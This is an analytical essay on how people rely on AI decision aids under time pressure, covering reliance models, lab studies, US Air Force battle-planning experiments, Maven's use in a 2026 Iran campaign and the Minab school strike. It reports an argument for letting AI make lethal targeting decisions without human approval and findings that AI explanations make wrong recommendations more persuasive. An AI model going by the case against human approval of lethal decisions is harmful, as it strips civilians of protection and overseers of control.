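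The threshold doesn't appear in that formula, so hurrying doesn't affect the break-even rate. Hurrying does change how much the person gains or loses, as the next table shows for the same head start of 0.5.

| Threshold | Unaided | When the aid is right | When the aid is wrong | Overall, aid right 90% of the time | Overall, aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unhurried) | 88% | 97% | 64% | 94% | 84% |
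| 0.75 (hurried) | 82% | 97% | 41% | 91% | 75% |
| 0.5 (very hurried) | 73% | 100% | 0% | 90% | 60% |

In the bottom row, the head start covers the whole distance to the threshold, so the person accepts whatever the aid recommends. The better aid raises accuracy from 73 to 90 percent. The poor aid lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points, compared with four for an unhurried person. In this model, reliable aids help the most when people have only seconds to decide. The prediction drawn from the trade-off, that an aid which merely makes people decide sooner will do the most harm in that situation, holds in the model only for unreliable aids.

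### Does advice really work like a head start?

If it does, its influence should fade as people take in more evidence. *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination* reports that when people had reason to expect one answer in simple visual judgments, their bias shrank as they took longer, at almost exactly the rate the model predicts. If AI advice works similarly, a short delay could undo much of the harm from a bad recommendation.

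But people can also let an expectation affect how they take in the evidence, as *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* found in a target-detection task. This bias can last however long they look. The Vincennes coordinator had time to look again, so this account explains his error better than a head start does.

Luke Strickland, Shayne Loft and colleagues have studied such aids in simulated air traffic control, where people judge whether two aircraft will pass too close. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 of these judgments, either unaided or with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time. In the model that fitted their answers, advice worked mainly by suppressing evidence for the opposite answer, so a person using it this way still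 has to look at the aircraft before deciding.

Strickland, Loft and colleagues varied the aid's reliability in a follow-up, *Automated decision aids* (2023). People treated an unreliable aid mostly as an adviser, but they counted a reliable aid's answer directly as evidence, and those who trusted it more gave its answer more weight as evidence. This may explain why Rovira's participants suffered most from recommendations when a usually reliable aid failed.

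People can also be more careful with a machine's advice than with a person's. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), participants looked for fractures in X-rays with advice supposedly from either an algorithm or a person. They took longer over the algorithm's advice and set a higher threshold before deciding. This shows that people don't automatically defer to a machine, at least when nobody is rushing them. Both conditions included advice, so the experiment can't show that the algorithm made anyone slower than they would have been alone.

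### What time pressure does to reliance

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), online volunteers prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. Some saw an AI's recommendation and a short explanation at the start. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. Second-best answers earned half marks, so the AI alone would have scored 70 percent.

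In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with a clock and a recommendation to spend no more than a minute on each patient.

| Condition | Score | Seconds per patient | Share of the AI's wrong or second-best answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timer | 66% | 86 | – |
| No AI, timer | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first, no timer | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first, timer | 74% | 41 | 59% |
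| Own answer first, no timer | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, timer | 76% | 55 | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice first, the timer significantly increased their reliance on its poor answers, from 41 to 59 percent. They still did far better than people who had a timer and no AI. The aid helped most under time pressure, but an organisation that looked only at overreliance would conclude that it was dangerous in those conditions.

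In an earlier experiment by the same group, each person worked both with and without the timer, and the experiment found no significant increase in overreliance. People who had learned to hurry mostly kept hurrying after the timer was removed. If officers do the same, a crew that has practised accepting recommendations in fast drills may keep accepting them when it has time to check.

The best recent evidence on professionals comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. For half the images they had a ten-second countdown.

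Without AI, participants' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points, and by 15.3 under the countdown. With AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points. The weight they gave the AI's advice, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it), rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

That rise is small, and the measure probably overstates reliance. It divides the distance a person moved from their first estimate by that distance plus the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. Suppose an expert first says 40 percent, the AI says 60, and two weeks later the expert ignores the AI and says 30. The expert moved away from the advice but still scores 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25. If estimates are more erratic under a countdown, the score could rise a little even if people trust the AI no more than they do without one. In a separate regression, the AI's influence rose by a similar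 amount, from 0.41 to 0.48, which makes a real effect more likely.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often AI advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. The key question was whether a sample contained more or less than 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. The experts changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of these and introduced one in 38, about 7 percent of all assessments. These changes did slightly more harm than good on the yes-or-no question, although the average estimate improved. If a military test of an aid that estimates aircraft threat reported only average error, it could hide the same problem.

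The countdown didn't increase the number of these harmful switches; there were 19 with it and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were off by 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, that difference may be due to chance.

Time pressure has a similar effect over much longer periods. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools. They estimated that AI saved 45 percent of the steps developers would have needed without it under the one-hour deadline, and 31 percent under the four-hour deadline. Simpler measures, such as the fraction of AI-written code that developers kept, showed no significant difference. But the researchers designed the study to validate their new measure and assumed that time pressure increases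 reliance, so the result is not strong independent evidence for that assumption.

Some studies find that people rely on automation more when time is short, but Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people relied on it less. They suggest that the effect depends on the task. It may also depend partly on when the advice arrives.

### Advice before or after the person's own judgment

According to Swaroop and colleagues, an earlier study by Cao and others had people answer for themselves before they saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on the AI. People in a hurry may keep whichever answer they have first, whether it is the AI's or their own.

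Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the machine's advice protects better against the machine's mistakes than against their own. In Swaroop's timed groups, it cut the share of poor advice that people followed from 59 to 44 percent, but it added 14 seconds per patient and hardly changed the overall score. That delay matters little to a crew with several minutes to decide, but it is probably too long for one facing a missile.

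Swaroop and colleagues found that answering before seeing the advice was worthwhile mainly for participants who relied heavily on poor advice. Under the timer, it raised their score on hard problems from 55 to 70 percent. The other participants did about as well either way and were generally faster when they saw the advice first. The analysis was exploratory and used only a subset of the data, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, trainers could identify people who tend to over-rely, because that tendency stayed fairly stable during the experiment.

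Confidence in a first answer also biases later judgment. In an experiment on judging moving dots, reported in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, people who were sure of their first decision were already leaning towards it when they saw more evidence, and they took in confirming evidence more readily than contrary evidence. This would be a serious drawback in a case like the Vincennes, where the crew formed the wrong view early. If an aid had reported that the aircraft was climbing only after they had given their judgment, the report might have been less likely to change their minds.

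People can follow bad advice even after committing to an answer. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated decisions about whether to kill. Participants briefly saw pictures of targets marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50.

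These participants could not look at the marked pictures again, whereas Swaroop's volunteers had all the rules and symptoms in front of them. Uncertain people who can't check the evidence may reasonably take another opinion seriously, especially if they assume that a machine built for the job is better than chance. The participants' mistake was to trust a machine they had no reason to think was accurate. The Patriot crews similarly had little evidence beyond what the system gave them.

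### Explanations and agreement

Designers often add an explanation to a recommendation so that users can judge whether to follow it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that explanations mostly made people more likely to agree with the AI. Marusich works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the 320 participants were online volunteers, who predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. They saw an AI's answer either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

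People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but they were no more accurate. The extra agreement came at least as much from cases where the AI was wrong as from cases where it was right. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The full delay would be longer than measured, because timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen.

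The explanations came from GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those available by late 2026. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but their explanations can presumably also make a mistake sound more convincing. Marusich and colleagues compared the wording of the explanations with that of newer models and expected similar results. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also warns that language models can make military users more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

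This seems to conflict with the Navy's experience that officers found it useful to see the evidence for and against an assessment. The difference may be that a generated explanation gives reasons for only one answer, whereas the Navy's display showed the evidence on both sides. An officer who sees only the case for "hostile" can check whether it is coherent, but a coherent case can still omit a fact that would change the assessment.

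Making advice easier to take in can also lead people to rely on it too much. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) had 32 people in headsets choose among four targets in a two-storey building under time pressure. The AI's suggestion was right 75 percent of the time. It appeared either on a small flat map or in the scene itself, as though the wearer could see through the walls. People relied on the AI too much with the second view, partly because the images looked so real. The researchers had expected that view to reduce mental effort and leave people more capacity to judge the advice. A clear recommendation may therefore not have the same benefits as a clear status display.

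In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70 percent of the time. Advice from three AIs improved accuracy compared with advice from one, but five brought no further gain. People relied on the AIs too much when nearly all of them agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but widespread disagreement confused people.

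A panel's unanimous answer deserves less weight when its members tend to make the same mistakes. If three AIs that are each right 70 percent of the time erred independently, their unanimous answers would be right about 93 percent of the time. If they always made identical errors, the figure would stay at 70 percent. Military systems that share a sensor or training data may be closer to the second case, and an operator who sees three matching labels cannot easily tell which case applies.

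### How far the results apply to officers

None of these experiments tested a sample of serving officers on a military decision, though the pathology staff and software developers did a version of their own jobs. The Navy's earlier display trials used experienced officers but didn't test the "threat" and "non-threat" labels separately.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make an officer worse at using it, but the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and didn't test the effect of a course.

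In Rosbach's study, pathology staff with more than 15 years' experience in the job put about 0.18 less weight on AI advice than those with under five. This seems sensible under the model, since people with better evidence should start out leaning less towards the advice. But people who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more, so an expert's confidence doesn't show that they are judging independently of it.

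There is little other research on experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice, and 20 of them used novices. The prediction that recommendations help novices more than experienced officers is therefore still mostly a deduction from the models. Attempts to improve people's judgment of the advice worked in seven studies, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six.

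### When the machine is much better than the person

Concern about overreliance assumes that people have something to add to an aid's recommendation. Frank Kendall, the US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, argued in July 2026 that this will stop being true. He said that once AI is better than people at deciding whom to kill, the military should "let the AI do it". In Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), Kendall points out that a machine is never afraid or tired. These are real advantages, given how badly fear and sleep loss affected police officers and SEAL trainees. He added two conditions: the machine should outperform people even at their best, and "you got to be confident of that".

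Much evidence supports him. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining the two tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than the person and increase it where the person was better. Similarly, in Marusich's later experiment, only 86 of the 320 participants were more accurate than the AI advising them. People may also give good advice too little weight. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier findings that operators shift towards an aid's diagnosis by less than they should.

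The head-start model shows how this happens. With the unhurried values used above, having a person check the machine's answers improves accuracy only if the machine is right less than about 95 percent of the time. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, the two together are right only 96.5 percent of the time, because the person overrules many more right answers than wrong ones. The check more than triples the error rate and also takes time. A more trusting person would overrule fewer right answers, but would also catch fewer of the machine's mistakes.

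So in this example, the person and the aid do better together than either would alone only in the middle range, from about 73 to 95 percent. Below that range the person would do better alone, and above it the aid would. The exact limits will differ for real aids, but a policy that always requires human approval doesn't account for the upper one.

It is very hard to establish whether a military system is above that limit. Kendall's examples included a rifle range with pop-up targets, where he thought it easy to imagine AI being perfect, and an F-16 that flew itself as well as an experienced pilot. The range has clear cues and known answers. The flight tested how well the software could fly, which is little evidence that it could tell an airliner from an attacker imitating one. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes fewer than one error in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 relevant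 cases without an error. They could collect those on a rifle range in a few days, but CSET notes that data about combat is scarce.

The cases also have to be relevant to the decision. As with Patriot, the person approving a shot needs to know how often the machine is right when it recommends firing, not how often it is right about all the aircraft it tracks.

Other retired officers would keep the final decision with people. Task & Purpose reported in June 2026 that Joseph Votel, a retired general, favoured using AI to help select targets because it can search huge amounts of data faster than people. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general, drew the line between AI that supports the process of finding and striking a target and AI that controls it. But if the person approving strikes nearly always accepts the recommendation, the machine is in effect making the decision, even though it formally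 only supports the process. CSET makes the more practical suggestions that commanders specify when and where crews may use an aid, and that people involved in lethal operations pass an examination before operating one.

A system may also be able to use human judgment without showing people the machine's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a scheme in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides only when they disagree. If each person is right 88 percent of the time, the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the first person and the AI disagree in about one case in five. The final answers are then right 96 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for one person who has seen the advice.

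When the machine is 99 percent accurate, even this scheme reaches only 98.3 percent, so it doesn't refute Kendall's argument. It also needs two people who haven't heard the machine's answer and, more importantly, evidence that doesn't all come from the same sensor. A warship might arrange that by having one officer assess a contact from visual reports or radio traffic while the system classifies it from radar. A lone battery with one radar and one minute to decide can't get an independent second opinion.

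## When machines produce plans and targets faster than people can check them

Planning software can now give a crew hundreds of options in the time they would need to work out one. Whether their decisions improve depends on how they use the time they save. They can spend it checking the software's proposals. But they can also consider more options, take on more tasks or attack more targets, and then each proposal may get less checking than one made by a person used to get.

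### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers built tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre, and the organisers compared the results with those of unaided crews. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

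DASH 2 covered only the choice of the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Henley gives the official results in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. DASH 3, held in September 2025, required whole courses of action, such as a plan for an airstrike or for moving aircraft from a damaged base. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), linked several tools.

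| Experiment | People without AI | With AI | Who produced the AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, official account | No figure given | Over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, from each of two companies | Software alone |
| DASH 2, a general's account | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds, not all of them viable | Software alone |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% of plans viable for the best tool | Software alone |
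| MASH | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in the same time | People using software |

The figures for DASH 2 don't fit together well. Henley writes that the machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. But three plans in 16 minutes is about 11 an hour, and 6,000 an hour is more than 500 times that. The numbers probably come from different tools or different problems.

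Accounts of the plans' quality also differ in tone. Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which quotes him, describes the errors as subtle, such as leaving out the right kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true if the unaided crews also made many errors. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and the general expected later versions to do better.

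The published figures describe what software produced much more than what people decided with its help. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared unaided crews with crews using the tools on speed, quantity and quality, but the accuracy result in the official account is for the software. Prospective buyers need to know how often a crew using the tool ends up with a sound plan, which the software's accuracy score doesn't measure. The pathologists who took advice from an AI, for example, changed right answers to wrong ones slightly more often than the reverse.

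### What 97 percent measured

Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, attributes the 97 percent in DASH 3 to the best of the tools tested, which came from seven teams. The highest of several scores tends to overstate how good the winning tool is. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce viable plans 85 percent of the time, and judges score 20 plans from each. The top tool would score about 95 percent on average, through luck alone. Such luck can't explain the gap between 97 and 48 percent, but a fair comparison would be between the best tool and the best human crew, or between the average tool and the human crews overall. The official account gives neither the best crew's score nor the average tool's.

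Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had also deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. Its article *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* describes air specialists who had one hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The specialists had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered parts of them.

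This resembles the pumping-station fire, where experienced chiefs had no pattern to match and had to work everything out slowly. The 48 percent result is good evidence of how people handle unfamiliar problems with unfamiliar data, but much weaker evidence of how the same people would plan an ordinary airstrike.

The winning tool also had help from its developers, who had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. This is a legitimate way to make software reliable, but somebody has to repeat it whenever the weapons, the enemy or the commander's intentions change, and the one-minute planning time doesn't include that work. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

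Neither account explains how the judges decided that a plan was "viable and tactically valid", or whether they knew which plans came from machines. Nobody carried out the plans against a real opponent. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, or made-up outputs, but a plan without them can still leave something out, which was the problem in DASH 2. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the people running DASH 3 manually added weather effects such as a closed airfield. An experiment set up this way could easily miss a plan that relied on the wrong sensor for a cloudy day.

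### MASH and the missing 45 minutes

MASH is the only one of these experiments with a published figure for people using the software. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to do one tasking, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. This is one officer's estimate, and part of the gain may come from a week's practice. Ohlund said in the same article that the analysis was not finished, but that early trends again showed much faster decisions.

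If Sochia is right, a tasking now takes about ten minutes, which saves about 45. His team could have spent that time looking for flaws in one plan, but he counted it as four or five more taskings. That is a natural view for a busy officer, and it matches the programme's aims. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* presents deciding faster than any adversary as the driving force behind MASH.

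*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later experiment that also looked at workload, in which a Space Force officer led the crew. The researchers thought a well-designed team of people and machines could free some of an operator's mental capacity. Such a crew could use that capacity for checking, provided its commander didn't assign more work instead.

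MASH also made checking harder in one respect. Its three tools worked in sequence. The first identified what was out there, the second matched weapons and other capabilities to it, and the third produced courses of action. If each tool is right 97 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right in 91 percent of cases. If each is right 90 percent of the time, that falls to 73 percent. Someone who reviews only the finished plan may also miss an earlier error, because the plan can be well made even if the first tool misidentified the target.

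### The arithmetic of checking

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, which is barely enough time to read a plan, one person would need 50 minutes to check the options for a single problem and almost 17 hours to check everything one tool produced in an hour. At a minute each, the options for one problem would take five hours.

Nobody would work through them all, of course. A crew in a hurry would more likely go down the list and take the first plan that passed a check. Let p be the share of plans that are valid and d the share of invalid plans that the check catches. If the crew never rejects a valid plan, and one plan's flaws have nothing to do with another's, then

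share of chosen plans that are valid = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Valid plans on the list | No checking | Check catches half of the bad plans | Check catches 90% of the bad plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.0% | 82.4% | 95.9% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 94.7% | 98.9% |
| 97% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.7% |

If 70 percent of the plans are valid and the check is perfect, the crew would look at 1.4 plans on average, which takes about 14 seconds. So a long list doesn't have to slow them down. But 300 options would give this crew no better a plan than ten, because the formula doesn't include the length of the list. Their results depend on the quality of the software and the check.

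Assuming that flaws are unrelated makes the software look better than it is. In the official account of DASH 2, changing one algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, so at least two-thirds of its bad recommendations had a common cause. This can help a good checker, who may find the fault once and then reject every plan that has it. But a checker who misses it in the first plan will probably miss it in the next, and trying more plans won't help.

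Ranking plans can worsen a fault they share. If the software ignores cloud, for example, it will rank plans that use a camera, which can't see through cloud, above plans that use radar, because the camera plans look cheaper and simpler. The first plan on the list is then more likely to be bad than one picked at random. Decision analysts call a more general form of this problem the optimiser's curse. The option with the best score often owes part of that score to an error, and the more options the software searches, the more chances it has to find one that looks good because of an error.

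### What an expert would do with 300 options

According to the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, an experienced battle manager would already have a typical response in mind and would look for something like it on the screen, rather than compare 300 options or even ten. If a plan near the top resembled their idea and they could imagine it working, they would take it. If nothing resembled it, they would probably ignore the list and use their own plan. The long list would therefore work as a single recommendation, because the software's ranking would determine which plan the expert tests first.

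The published DASH results can't confirm this because they don't show which plans crews chose, how far down the list they looked, or whether they had an idea of their own first. The Air Force could easily record all three, and the data would also test the 1988 hypothesis that people under time pressure either ignore aids that offer options or do worse with them.

Ohlund reasonably argues for generating many plans, because a commander with several ready can switch if the situation changes. A bomber, for example, may be able to reach its target by several routes, each with different risks and support needs, such as refuelling or jamming. Real alternatives might also replace the throwaway plans that staffs add to satisfy the manual. But a reserve plan is only useful if somebody has checked it, and four plans that differ in kind are easier to check than 300 variations.

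Subtle errors are harder to catch because the checker has to notice something missing. Anybody can reject a plan that assigns tanks to an air mission. To reject one with the wrong sensor, a battle manager has to know which sensors work in which weather, look up the forecast, and imagine the pilot arriving over the target and being unable to see it. People can use mental simulation to find only the failures they know can happen. And because the plan otherwise looks good, experts who rely on quick pattern matching will tend to accept it.

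The crews in DASH 3 needed the software because they didn't know enough to write good plans, and for the same reason many of them probably couldn't have found a subtle flaw in one. Accepting every plan from a tool that is right 97 percent of the time would still be much better than relying on their own plans, which were right 48 percent of the time. The danger is that the tool will be used in conditions that the experiment didn't include, and that nobody in the room will be able to tell.

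Checking a plan can be easier than making one. A crew can compare the fuel a plan needs with the fuel an aircraft carries, and software can do that even faster. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and thought they were a good starting point. An experienced officer could well save time by repairing such a plan, but a beginner may not see which parts need repair.

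### Maven and the campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and US forces used AI to plan strikes on a scale that none of the experiments had approached. They relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program where staff can pick targets and plan strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that Maven can also suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions. Anthropic's language model Claude scans and summarises documents for the system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

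O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, also gave Congress the 13,000 figure. In Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*, he credits Maven and a related data system with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also writes that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. These timelines must cover different stages of the work, and neither measures how long a person spent deciding whether a target was legitimate.

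Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI could cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds. Both claims may be true, but a person could make that final decision after an hour of study or with a single click.

The case for using software to sift the data is strong, because most of it would otherwise go unchecked. Before Maven, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from one company's satellites.

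Striking 1,000 targets in a day, an average of one every 86 seconds, doesn't prove that proper checking was impossible, because many people can work at once and analysts had prepared many of the targets long before. At 30 minutes each, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work. 63 people could do that in one eight-hour shift, and a large military can find that many. Stanley's statement doesn't include the number of reviewers or the time they took.

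A problem arises if the number of targets grows but the number of reviewers doesn't. Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours and one target in a hundred is a mistake.

| | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review each target | 48 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Mistaken targets on the list | 1 | 10 |
| Share of mistakes caught (invented) | 90% | 50% |
| Mistaken targets struck, on average | 0.1 | 5 |

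Ten times as many targets lead to 50 times as many mistaken strikes, even though the list is as accurate as before. The catch rates are guesses, but mistaken strikes would very likely grow faster than the number of targets unless reviewers had not needed most of their 48 minutes.

Few review times have been published, and the best-known comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. His sources said the system's error rate was roughly 10 percent. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its systems only helped analysts. If the 20-second figure is accurate, officers could catch hardly any mistakes other than a target who was not a man.

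Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that the windows for reviewing targets in the Iran campaign were "exceedingly small", but he did not say how long they were. He also warned that one design flaw can cause outsized problems because machines now do so much of the combining of intelligence.

### Has Maven made strikes more accurate?

In older tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The technology has changed a great deal since then, so these results are of little use for judging the system used in 2026.

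Correct detection may not be enough to prevent civilian harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

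If the survivor's account is right, the software correctly detected the vehicle. Somebody had to judge, in the middle of a raid and straight after an alert, whether its passengers were a threat. The police experiments suggest that people in that position expect an enemy. But someone who had spotted the same vehicle without the software might have made the same judgment.

Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven has reduced harm to civilians. Such evidence would also be hard to produce at present. When Airwars asked about a deadly strike for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI. Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare them with strikes that didn't. A rise in civilian deaths after Maven's introduction wouldn't establish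 its effect either, because the wars and the rules for fighting them also changed.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers.

In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that a preliminary Pentagon investigation pointed to the US military, with an intelligence error as the probable reason the school was hit. The military then opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). President Trump said in June that he hadn't read the report and that "I don't think it was us", as quoted in a reconstruction of the strike that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published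 in July. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor, so the public's information about the cause comes mostly from unnamed officials.

These officials broadly agree about how the school became a target. It stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and in satellite images from 2013 the two were part of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, but the entry in the US target database dated from before the fence.

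Several things could have revealed the mistake:

- When targeting data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify it with newer imagery, The New York Times (2026) reported.
- An analyst had left a note identifying the building as a school, but in a system with no connection to the one used for targeting. The technology site The Decoder describes the missed note and the flaws in the databases.
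- A separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes to the compound, but its findings never reached the database.
- The software used to develop targets displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored these repeatedly for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
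- The school appeared in public sources, including a list of Iranian businesses.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no independent evidence to check their computer against. For the Minab strike, the military had plenty, some of it years old, but either it didn't reach the people who approved the strike or they went ahead despite it.

### Old data or too little time?

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame human error. The base was a deliberate target, meaning that people had selected it in advance, and it had probably been on a list Central Command had built over decades. AI was mostly helping with unknown or moving targets. People would have reviewed the list again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare old and new images pixel by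 pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did. On this account, more AI would have helped, because an image comparison or even an internet search could have found the school.

Two earlier US strikes give this reading some support. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. The military made both mistakes when it was not hitting 1,000 targets in a day.

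Still, the claim that AI would have caught the error depends on a check that nobody is known to have run. An AI that summarised the existing database would have repeated the error. The military already had tools that could compare images, but they were of no use if reviewers had to become suspicious before using them. The machine should look for anomalies first, without waiting for a person to spot one.

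The other possible explanation is the pace. CNN's sources said analysts couldn't update all the information before the strikes began, and "expediency" suggests somebody knew about the warnings and decided there was no time for them. O'Connor also cites media reports of over-reliance on AI. The analysts might have reached the entry for Minab if there had been fewer targets or the strikes had started later.

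This reading also has a gap, because the haste may not have been caused by AI. Political leaders and commanders chose the date and size of the opening attack, and a large surprise attack would have put analysts under pressure with any software. Maven may have encouraged commanders to plan for 1,000 targets by making that number possible. It may also have freed analysts from other work, so that they could check more entries. The public evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities. It also doesn't show automation bias, since nobody has established that a reviewer accepted an AI's output on this target without checking it.

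The two readings are compatible, since an old database entry explains why the school was on the list and a lack of time or care explains why it stayed there. To say more about AI's role, investigators would need to know whether Maven ranked or recommended this target, who dismissed the warnings and when, and how long each reviewer spent reviewing it. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Their answer is presumably in the unreleased findings.

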